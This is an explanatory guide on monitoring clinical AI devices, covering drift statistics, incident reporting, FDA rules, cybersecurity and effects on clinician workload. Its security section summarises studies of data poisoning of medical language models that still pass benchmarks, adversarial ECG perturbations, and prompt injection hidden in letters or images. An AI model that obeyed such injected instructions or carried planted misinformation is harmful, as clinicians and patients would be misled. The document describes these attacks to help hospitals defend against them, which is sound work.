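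Before an update goes live, the clinical lead should have the new version number, the new error rates with confidence intervals, and any new exclusions. The hospital should then run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, recommends that hospitals keep a fixed test set for this purpose and update it when necessary. Data from the 52 diseased and 150 healthy patients in the ECG device's local test would be enough for this set.

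Testing both versions on the same tracings makes even a small set informative. Suppose the new version misses eight patients whom the old one found, and finds none whom the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The hospital should not give these cases to the maker for training, because later versions would then be tested on cases they were trained on, which can inflate their results. The hospital also has to check current cases, because a fixed set can't show whether the clinic's patients have changed.

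### A monthly check

Suppose the clinic with 20% prevalence sends every flagged patient for an echocardiogram and reviews 50 of them each month. At a PPV of 55%, the calculation is:

Expected number confirmed = 50 × 0.55 = 27.5

Standard deviation = √(50 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 3.5

The standard deviation measures how much the count typically varies by chance. Two standard deviations below the expected count is 20.5, so 20 or fewer confirmed cases should prompt an investigation. If nothing is wrong, a count this low will still occur in about 2% of months, or about once every three and a half years.

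A count above 20 is only mildly reassuring. The monthly check would catch a fall in PPV to 35% about four times out of five, but a fall to 45% less than one time in three. If the clinic adds up three months of results, the limit becomes 70 confirmed cases out of 150, and a fall to 45% would trigger an investigation about 70% of the time. The clinic can use the monthly count to find large declines quickly and the three-month count to find smaller ones.

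A low count can have causes other than a faulty device. If prevalence falls to 15%, for example, the expected count drops from 27.5 to about 23, and the count will reach the limit in roughly one month in five even though the device works as before. Comparing the count with the share of all patients flagged helps narrow down the cause.

| What has happened | Patients flagged | Confirmed, out of 50 flags |
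|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 27.5 |
| Prevalence falls to 15% | 27% | 23 |
| Specificity falls to 76% | 36% | 23 |
| Sensitivity falls to 59% | 25% | 23 |

More flags and fewer confirmations suggest that the device is raising more false alarms. Fewer flags and fewer confirmations could mean that the disease has become less common, which is harmless, or that the device is missing more people who have it. Referral records can show whether the patients have changed, but the clinic can only find out whether more cases are being missed by checking patients the device didn't flag. The clinic would need several months of data to tell 25% from 27%.

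The investigation should start with simple explanations, by checking whether all 50 patients had their scans, whether the software version has changed on the device or on an ECG machine, and whether the unconfirmed flags come mostly from one machine or one referring practice. If clinicians have begun to scan only the flagged patients who already worry them, the share confirmed will rise, which could hide a real decline in the device's performance.

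The limit also has to suit the current version of the device and the clinic using it. If an update changed the sensitivity to 80% and the specificity to 88%, the expected number of true flags in every 50 would rise to 31 and the limit to 24. A hospital that kept the old limit of 20 could miss a serious decline. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, only about 4.6 of every 50 flags are true, so only a count of zero would fall below the limit. That clinic should base its limit on flags collected over a much longer period.

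### Finding missed cases

Clinicians cannot find the patients a device missed by reviewing only those it flagged. If the sensitivity of the ECG device fell from 84% to 59%, the number of missed cases per 1,000 patients would rise from 32 to 82, but clinicians would see only that the device was flagging slightly fewer patients.

As in a silent trial, measuring sensitivity requires scanning a random sample of unflagged patients. The sample must be random because doctors would otherwise choose the patients who look ill. At 20% prevalence, about 7 in a sample of 150 would have the disease if sensitivity had not changed, and about 16 would if it had fallen to 59%. Finding 13 or more would be a warning.

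Sampling works badly when the disease is rare. At 2% prevalence, a sample of 150 ECGs would contain, on average, less than one missed case. It takes less work to start from the diagnosis. Every few months, the hospital lists everyone newly diagnosed with Disease X by any route and checks what the device reported on their earlier ECGs. This overestimates the device's sensitivity, because a flag makes a diagnosis more likely and some patients it missed remain undiagnosed. But if the device flagged 85% of newly diagnosed patients last year and 65% this year, the hospital should find out why.

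### Who monitors, and how to stop

The maker of an AI device has to run a quality system, look for problems and report certain events to the FDA. The FDA's draft guidance says makers should generally also have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, covering changes in patients, inputs and users' behaviour. But most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, where the FDA generally doesn't require the plan in the submission unless the rules for that type of device call for one. The FDA can require monitoring for a whole device type when a novel device goes through its De Novo route, and can make monitoring a condition of approval for high-risk devices. A hospital should ask the maker what it measures rather than assume somebody is checking accuracy.

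The maker can compare accuracy across sites only if hospitals send it their echocardiogram results. Helsedirektoratet expects an organisation to control the quality of the inputs to any AI system it uses, validate the system periodically on clinical data, and record where its predictions differ from what happened to patients. Systems that act more independently need more monitoring. A contract should state which results the hospital will send, how soon the maker will respond, and who pays.

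Bedside clinicians should report odd outputs, record why they overrode the device, and know the answers to five questions. They do not need to calculate standard deviations. The summary page for the ECG device might answer the five questions as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who monitors it? | The clinical lead for cardiology, with a named deputy |
| Which measures? | Flags confirmed, share of patients flagged, recordings rejected, and missed cases |
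| How often? | Monthly for flags and rejections, every three months for missed cases |
| What triggers action? | 20 or fewer confirmed out of 50, 70 or fewer out of 150, or any suspected harm |
| How do we stop using it? | Call the duty manager, who can hide the output at any hour |

Some faults justify taking the device out of use immediately, such as results attached to the wrong patient, a wrong dose, or a serious injury that the device may have contributed to. A low monthly count usually justifies investigating before stopping use, because the device may still be better than having none. If the fault affects one ECG machine, the hospital can disconnect that machine and leave the others connected.

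Staff need to know what to do without the device. The hospital should then review patients who had a result since the last satisfactory check, starting with those for whom a wrong result could have delayed treatment. Keeping the software running with its output hidden may help the team find out whether a correction works before clinicians see the results again.

### What adverse event reports and recalls show

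Public records are of little help in monitoring AI devices. The FDA had authorised 691 of these devices by July 2023. The public summaries for 496 of them (72%) reported no safety assessment, and only 42 summaries mentioned potential risks to health. By November 2024 the FDA's database held 489 adverse event reports about 36 of the devices (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) and none about the other 655.

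Those 655 were not necessarily safe, because a missed diagnosis enters the database only if someone later discovers the disease, remembers the device and decides to file a report.

Makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls involved software. The software problems included flipped images, wrong doses and a program that could bring up another patient's scan for comparison. One recall was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment. Recalls for a weak battery and for grease that showed up on head scans had nothing to do with AI. Recall counts are therefore a better measure of problems with the whole product than of problems with its model.

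An analysis by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. Some early recalls may happen because makers look for faults and correct them quickly. Either way, a hospital has good reason to check a new device more often in its first year.

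Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Even those reports can be hard to interpret. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. It would not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. User confusion is also a safety problem if several people misread the same display.

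### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern the TruDi Navigation System, which helps ear, nose and throat surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

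The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Tuoi Tre News notes that Reuters could not verify the allegations.

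Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between any injury and the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it.

The increase from about 3 reports a year to about 25 is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. The reports do not include the number of operations, and if surgeons' use of the system grew by the same proportion, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and lawsuits can prompt people to report events they would not otherwise have reported. The same surgeon performed both operations that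 led to the lawsuits, so these two cases are not enough to separate the effect of the device from the way one person used it.

It is also unclear whether the AI performs the task that allegedly failed. Acclarent described its algorithm as identifying structures in the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports are about the instruments' position, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software might have interfered with the tracking, but so might a sensor fault or an error in matching the scan to the patient's head. To determine the cause, investigators would need the system's logs, the software version, and scans showing where the instrument actually was.

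Even before the lawsuits end, surgeons can compare the displayed position with a landmark they can see, repeat the comparison during the operation, and stop relying on the display if the two disagree. Hospitals should also retest a familiar product when its maker adds AI, even if the old version had a good record.

### Monitoring across hospitals

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that many of these devices are evaluated "primarily through retrospective testing or static benchmarks", as quoted in Radiology Business' *FDA seeks feedback on regulating AI-enabled medical devices*. The agency asked for methods already in use at scale, including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs, and accepted comments until 1 December 2025. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled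 Medical Devices* (2025) stresses that the request set no proposed or final expectations for makers.

Congress has since told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety once AI devices are in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency also moved the January 2025 draft guidance, which includes the advice on monitoring plans, onto its list of top priorities to finalise over the following 12 months.

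The FDA may struggle to do much more itself. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI scientists, whose work included checking whether models deteriorated over time, had lost about 15 people since early 2025. The FDA's parent department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

A registry that collects results from many hospitals could reveal problems that no single hospital would notice. Suppose the PPV of the ECG device fell from 55% to 50% everywhere. One clinic reviewing 50 flags would expect 25 confirmed cases instead of 27.5, a difference that would look like chance. Twenty such clinics together would expect 500 instead of 550, a drop of more than three standard deviations. The FDA's adverse event database cannot reveal such a drop because it does not record how often a device was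 used or how often it was right.

A registry's accuracy figures are only as reliable as its reference standard. If it uses the radiologist's report as the correct answer, and radiologists tend to follow the software, the software will look accurate even when both are wrong. Before joining, a hospital should ask whether the registry separates results by software version and threshold, how it finds missed cases, and whether it has published any results for the device.

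### Reporting a suspected failure

Not every wrong output is a failure. Nearly half of the ECG device's flags are false even when it works as described, and a clinician who reported each one would bury the important reports. Ordinary errors belong in the monthly count. Clinicians should file an incident report when:

- a patient died or was seriously hurt, or nearly was, and the device may have contributed;
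- an output was impossible or belonged to another patient;
- the same kind of error keeps happening, or began after an update;
- the device gave no result, or gave it too late, and nobody noticed.

They should do this the same day, without waiting for proof that the device was responsible. US reporting rules cover a device that "has or may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, and the person at the bedside can seldom determine the cause.

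The first report normally goes to the hospital's incident system and the device's clinical lead, who can warn colleagues and stop the device if necessary. If a device may have contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. Reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody is voluntary, and hospitals can do it through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting programme. Individual clinicians can also use MedWatch, which matters most in private practices because the hospital reporting requirements don't apply to doctors' offices. In the UK, clinicians can report through the Yellow Card scheme.

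A report of a problem with an AI device should give the product name, software version, device identifier, date and time, what the device showed, what the clinician did, and what turned out to be true. An investigator can do little with "AI missed diagnosis", but the maker can reproduce the case from "Version 2.1 reported Disease X unlikely on a clean 12-lead ECG from machine B; echocardiogram nine days later showed a 19 mm wall; treatment delayed". The report should leave out the patient's name, but the hospital should keep the original tracing and the device's log, because an update or a routine deletion could remove the only evidence of what went wrong.

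## Security of AI devices and what clinicians should do about it

A device may malfunction because of a software fault or an attack. Clinicians usually cannot tell which from the screen, but they do not need to, because the first steps in either case are to care for the patient without the device and call the people who can investigate. An attack can make the device unavailable, make its output wrong or expose patients' data.

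Most of the risk comes from weaknesses that AI devices share with other connected devices, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Criminals have exploited these weaknesses in hospitals many times. The evidence for attacks on AI models themselves comes mostly from laboratories.

### When the device is unavailable

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that nobody can use them or the systems that rely on them. Hospitals under attack often disconnect unaffected systems too, to stop the attack from spreading. An AI device can therefore become unavailable even if it was not attacked.

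Several such outages occurred in autumn 2026. A hospital in Falls City kept its emergency room open but diverted critical patients and worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). In New Mexico, UNM Health System cancelled clinic appointments and sent ambulances elsewhere, as EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) reports.

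An attack on a supplier can have similar effects. On 11 March 2026, the US device maker Stryker announced that a cyberattack had disrupted its internal Microsoft systems. Stryker runs LIFENET, which paramedics use to send ECGs from the ambulance so that hospital staff can prepare to treat a heart attack before the patient arrives.

Accounts of what happened to LIFENET conflict. Stryker told hospitals in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the system "continues to function normally". But according to RTTNews' *Cyberattack disrupts systems at medical device maker Stryker*, Maryland's emergency medical authority reported that it was mostly down in some areas and asked ambulance crews to pass on patients' details by radio instead. The likely explanation, from the security journalist Brian Krebs, is that a number of hospitals had disconnected from Stryker's online services as a precaution, so LIFENET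 could have been working while those hospitals received nothing from it.

The fallback for an AI device often has to be a different test. The FDA's hypothetical ECG device, for example, needs the recorded voltages and looks for a pattern that people usually cannot see. A spoken description of the ECG would be useless for this device, though it is a reasonable fallback when a doctor will interpret it.

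Some AI products also depend on an outside supplier because they send patient data to a language model on another company's computers. If that company has an outage, withdraws the model or replaces it, the product may stop working or behave differently even though the hospital has changed nothing. The Stryker attack is evidence of the danger of depending on a supplier, but it involved a data connection, not an AI model. Before buying, a hospital should ask the maker which outside models the product needs and what happens when it can't reach them.

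Clinicians may see an error message or nothing at all. Software that sends an alert only when it finds something looks the same when it is switched off as when every patient is well. The ECG device flags about 30% of patients in the clinic with 20% prevalence, so the chance that it would flag none of 20 patients in a row is less than one in 1,000. A nurse who notices such a run should report it. Staff should not restart or reconnect equipment unless security staff ask them to, because doing so can destroy evidence or let an intruder back in.

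### When the output is wrong

Any connected device can give wrong results if someone changes its settings, its software or the link between a result and a patient. Software faults can also cause wrong results without an attack, and have led to recalls of AI devices.

An intruder, or a technician restoring the software after an outage, could leave the ECG device on the high threshold from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. In the clinic with 20% prevalence, the device would then miss 80 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 32. But the monthly review of 50 flags would look better than before, because echocardiograms would confirm about 38 of them (75%) instead of about 28 (55%). The clinic could notice the problem from the share of patients flagged, which would fall from 30% to 16%.

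Three other causes of wrong output are particular to AI. One is data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the data a model learns from. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text, or one word fragment in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. The corrupted models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. This was a laboratory study, but it suggests that a hospital cannot rule out poisoning by checking a model's average accuracy, so the developer has to control where the training data come from.

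Another threat is a manipulated input, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the model's output is wrong. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, made small changes to single-lead ECGs. A model that classified heart rhythms then misclassified 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly, although experts could not see the changes. This too was a laboratory result. In a hospital, an attacker would have to alter recordings before the model received them, and anyone with that access could do damage more simply, for instance by deleting the recordings. This attack is therefore probably a smaller risk to most hospitals than ransomware.

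Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They receive their instructions and the material they work on as the same kind of text, so a model may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a referral letter or an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried 594 such attacks on four models, and all four were susceptible. The study used stored images, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results may not apply to current products. The ECG device is not open to this attack because it does not read text.

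The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) treats hidden instructions as a practical threat to organisations in general, and advises them not to let any internal system that reads untrusted outside material change records without human validation. A clinician who uses a scribe or a tool that summarises letters should therefore check each change to the record against the original letter before approving it, because the summary may leave out whatever misled the model.

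Clinicians may notice results that do not fit the patient, a sudden change across many patients, or a recommendation unrelated to anything in the record. None of these proves an attack. *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organisations, warns that an attack is hard to tell from drift unless a hospital has clear performance measures. The routine monthly figures are therefore also useful for security.

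A clinician who suspects that a device's output is wrong should set it aside, check the patient another way, and ask for the input and output to be kept. An estimate the clinician made before seeing the output also helps, because tampering with the output would not change the estimate.

### When patient data leak

Patient data are usually lost through ordinary theft from a hospital or one of its suppliers. The same attack can also disrupt care. The one on UNM Health System involved cancelled appointments as well as a claimed theft of patient and employee data. An AI device may put the data in more places if its maker or an outside model supplier keeps copies.

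Attackers can also use a model to learn about the people whose records it was trained on. In a model inversion attack, they query the model repeatedly to reconstruct parts of its training data. In an inference attack, they may try to find out whether a particular person's record was in that data. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists both as concerns, along with the risk that someone could identify patients in "anonymous" data by combining it with other sources. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on models in laboratories, while thefts of ordinary hospital records happen regularly.

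Clinicians seldom notice a data leak, but possible signs include another patient's details in an output or a login they don't recognise on their own account. They should report either one the same day and let the privacy office decide whether it counts as a breach. US privacy rules generally give the hospital no more than 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the patients affected, and any delay in handling the report uses up part of that time.

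Clinicians can also leak patient data themselves by pasting a patient's letter into a chatbot that the hospital has not approved. Removing the name may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis, a date and a town can together identify someone.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software built for authorised security testing, whose AI agents search for weaknesses and try them one after another. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime.

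In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, against healthcare and other sectors since at least August (Salina Post, 2026, *FBI warning*). Some intruders took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. On 5 December, the FBI announced that cyberattack campaigns had been under way across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" in that announcement because of a presidential order (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

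These warnings are about attackers using AI against organisations' computer systems. They do not report a campaign against medical devices or the AI models inside them, but a hospital should still take them seriously because its AI devices run on the same kinds of systems. The advice is fairly reassuring, since the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

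Because automated attacks move so quickly, the FBI advises organisations to let their systems cut off affected computers automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. This is sensible, but it affects clinicians directly, since a ward could lose a device before anyone has had time to warn the staff there.

### What US law requires of makers

Since March 2023, US law has set security duties for makers applying to sell a "cyber device", meaning one with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to a cyber threat. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to qualify. In its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA reads the definition broadly and counts even a device with only a USB port as able to connect to the internet.

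Makers of cyber devices must:

- have a plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing those that they or outside researchers discover;
- provide updates on a regular, justified cycle for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but less urgent;
- provide updates as soon as possible, outside that cycle, for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
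- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

The list of components matters because many products share the same components. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in common third-party components that raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices. When another such flaw appears, security staff can search up-to-date lists to find which of the hospital's devices contain the component, instead of having to ask every manufacturer.

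The law's duties apply only to makers that submit an application to the FDA, so an older device may fall outside them if its maker has not filed one since the law took effect. They also do not cover an AI scribe that is not a medical device, so the hospital has to put similar terms in the contract. The law requires makers to provide updates, but a hospital remains exposed if it doesn't install them.

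Much of the FDA's advice on security labelling is for specialists. A hospital could divide the information like this.

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| Bedside clinicians | How to tell that the device is offline, what to do instead, and a phone number that works when the network is down |
| Clinical lead | Dates and effects of updates, what the device can do when disconnected, and when the maker will stop supporting it |
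| Security staff | Component list, network connections, vulnerability notices, updates, access controls, logs and backups |

The end of support matters to the clinical lead because the maker may then stop fixing vulnerabilities. The device may become easier to attack even while its accuracy stays the same, and replacing it can take a long time. Urgent security updates also need the lead's attention because they could change the device's results. It is worth running the stored test cases before installing an update, but the hospital should not leave a critical vulnerability open for weeks while it arranges a larger study.

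### A downtime plan for the ECG device

Suppose the clinic with 20% prevalence records 40 ECGs each working day. One Monday morning, security staff find that an intruder has gained access to the server that runs the ECG device, and they disconnect the server. They learn from the logs that the intruder got in five working days earlier and raised the device's threshold to the high setting. The device is out of use for three working days.

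While the AI is unavailable, clinicians keep reading ECGs for heart attacks and rhythm problems. Patients with worrying symptoms or an affected close relative go straight for an echocardiogram. For everyone else, staff write "AI result not available" in the notes and add the patient to a waiting list. They save each recording on the ECG machine, because the AI cannot analyse a paper printout later. These patients can wait a few days because heart walls usually thicken slowly, but the fallback plan should set a limit, perhaps two weeks, after which the clinic starts scanning them in order of risk. An AI device that alerts clinicians to strokes would need a fallback that works within minutes.

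An outage may also affect the echocardiogram service. In September 2026, an outage at a Missouri hospital disrupted records, imaging transfers and the routing of emergency patients, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). So the clinic needs at least one ultrasound machine that can record and store a scan without the network.

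**Notification.** Whoever notices the problem phones the security desk and the duty manager, using numbers printed beside the ECG machines. The duty manager tells the clinical lead, who tells the clinic's staff and any practices that send it ECGs. Security staff contact the maker and, if there are signs of a crime, the authorities. The first message needs to say only that the device is off, since when, what to do instead, when the next message will come, and that staff should not rely on results from the previous week, even though nobody yet knows whether they were wrong.

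**Review of affected patients.** The clinic has 200 patients with doubtful results and 120 with none.

| Patients | Number | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful result, not flagged | 168 | Looks first for anyone whose scan was cancelled or postponed, then reruns all the recordings |
| Doubtful result, flagged | 32 | Goes ahead with their echocardiograms |
| Seen during the outage | 120 | Runs the saved recordings when the device is back |

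Rerunning the recordings at the device's normal threshold should flag about 61 of the 200 patients instead of 32. Of the roughly 29 newly flagged patients, about 10 would have Disease X. The clinic contacts all 29, explains what happened and offers each an echocardiogram. The device would still miss about six other patients with the disease, as expected when it works as described. If the intruder could also have altered the recordings, the clinic has to take new ECGs instead of rerunning the old ones.

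The 120 saved recordings should produce about 36 flags, so the clinic should book extra scanning time before the device returns. If anyone was seriously harmed, the hospital also files the usual reports.

Before a device returns to service after an intrusion, security staff confirm that the intruder no longer has access and work with the maker to restore the software from a clean copy. The clinical lead checks the version number and threshold against the device's summary page. The team then runs the 202 stored tracings from the original local test, which it should keep offline so that an intruder cannot change them. Helsedirektoratet recommends security testing even when a hospital has not changed a system, because testing can reveal unauthorised changes. The same version at the same threshold should normally give the same 202 answers as before, so even one difference needs an explanation.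 If the maker has installed a new version, some answers may legitimately change, and the team compares error rates as it would after any update.

Because the stored tracings do not test the live connection, the clinic runs the device for one day with its output hidden and checks that each result reaches the right patient's record. The device should flag about 12 of the day's 40 patients, but chance could put the count anywhere from about 6 to 18, so the count can reveal a failed connection but not a modest loss of accuracy. If these checks pass, the clinical lead and the head of security approve the restart. The clinical lead then tells everyone who received the first message that the device is back in use, and the clinic starts working through the saved recordings.

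## Effects on workload and burnout

Monitoring a device, testing its updates and preparing for outages take staff time, yet manufacturers often promote AI as a way to save time and reduce burnout. A device may well speed up one task, but it can create other work, sometimes for people in a different department.

### Time, effort and burnout

Studies of workload measure several different outcomes, and an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the others.

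| Outcome | What it covers | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a task | Reading one scan or writing one note | Software logs or a stopwatch |
| Total working time | The whole day, including evening work at home | Rotas, diaries and logs of when staff use the record system |
| Mental effort | How demanding the work feels | Questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things |
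| Burnout | Exhaustion and detachment after long-term stress at work | Questionnaires such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory or the Professional Fulfillment Index |

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation in primary care* shows the difference between the first two rows. In simulated consultations, documentation took 36% of the time without an AI scribe and 11% with one, but the consultations were not significantly shorter.

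Burnout rates are hard to compare between studies because researchers define burnout in different ways. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. None used the full 22-question Maslach inventory, and some used a single question.

### How a faster task can add work

*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that AI can shorten the time it takes to read a chest X-ray when it detects nothing abnormal and lengthen it when there is an abnormality.

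False marks take time to reject and sometimes to document. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images. It also cites evidence that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if the AI detected it. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false mark. This is useful when the decision was close, but doing it for every obvious false alarm slows them down.

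AI can also shift work to other departments. If nodule software finds more small nodules, the radiologist may finish sooner while the CT department books more follow-up scans and the lung clinic sees more patients. Interviewees in Northern Ireland raised the possibility of such bottlenecks in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026), although the region had not yet adopted AI for lung cancer.

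Managers may use up the time AI saves by raising targets. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day at six minutes each, which takes six hours. AI cuts the time to five minutes per scan, and the hospital raises the daily target to 72 scans. The radiologist still reads for six hours, but now has 12 more diagnoses to get right. Patients get their results sooner, which may justify the change, but the radiologist's workload has not fallen.

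*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* similarly predicts that, across radiology as a whole, growth in imaging will probably offset the productivity gains from AI over the next five years. The paper's model also suggests that current detection and triage tools will barely change workload, while tools that draft reports will have a larger effect.

### Screening mammography

The strongest evidence that an AI device can reduce clinical work comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI arm, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

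| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.2% fewer readings in the AI arm. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the trial does not show how much time radiologists saved. The radiologists read each image before turning on the AI's marks, which may have added some time, but each reading would have had to take about 80% longer to cancel out the saving.

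The additional work was small compared with the reading time saved. The AI arm had 65 more consensus meetings and 83 more recalls, and nearly all of the additional recalls were of women who had cancer. At 30 seconds a reading, avoiding 48,444 readings would save about 400 hours. Even if each additional recall took a radiologist an hour, the recalls would take only 83 hours.

The trial's latest results suggest that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both arms. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was lower in the AI arm, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer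 cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI in clinical practice* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) states that AI in breast screening finds more cancers but also produces more false positives, and that checking these increases radiologists' overall workload. Workload did not increase in the MASAI trial, where the AI arm had only seven more false positives. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and readers' workload fell by 33.5%. Results could be worse with other software or a lower threshold for recall.

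The workload reduction in MASAI also depended on removing a second reading. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there could not expect a similar reduction.

### Diagnostic imaging and burnout

The evidence from other kinds of imaging is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China in 2023. They counted as burned out anyone who scored at least 27 for emotional exhaustion or at least 10 for depersonalisation (a detached attitude to patients) on the Maslach inventory. After weighting to make the groups more alike, 40.9% of regular AI users were burned out, compared with 38.6% of other radiologists. The association was stronger among radiologists who used AI most often and those with low acceptance of it.

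The survey cannot show that AI caused the burnout, because it recorded both at the same time. Overworked radiologists may have turned to AI for help. Before weighting, AI users read a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the others, and the gap in burnout was 5.6 percentage points. Weighting reduced the gap to 2.3 points, but AI users still read slightly more images (120 against 112) and worked slightly longer (44 hours a week against 42). Unmeasured differences, such as the quality of leadership, could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

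A later survey suggested the opposite. *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed radiologists and technicians at 68 Chinese hospitals in 2024. Parikh and Lexa report that radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. AI may become more helpful with practice, but radiologists who burned out may also have stopped using it or left their jobs.

Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and conflicting to show whether AI reduces burnout in radiology. They describe a systematic review of 48 studies on efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but meta-analyses of the 12 studies similar enough to combine found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or potential conflict of interest.

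Gong and colleagues found only three imaging studies that measured mental effort, and rated the evidence as very low certainty. One of the three covered only 91 cases at a German hospital. Reading time for prostate MRI rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes after the hospital introduced AI, apparently in the more complex cases, and radiologists did not find the work any less demanding.

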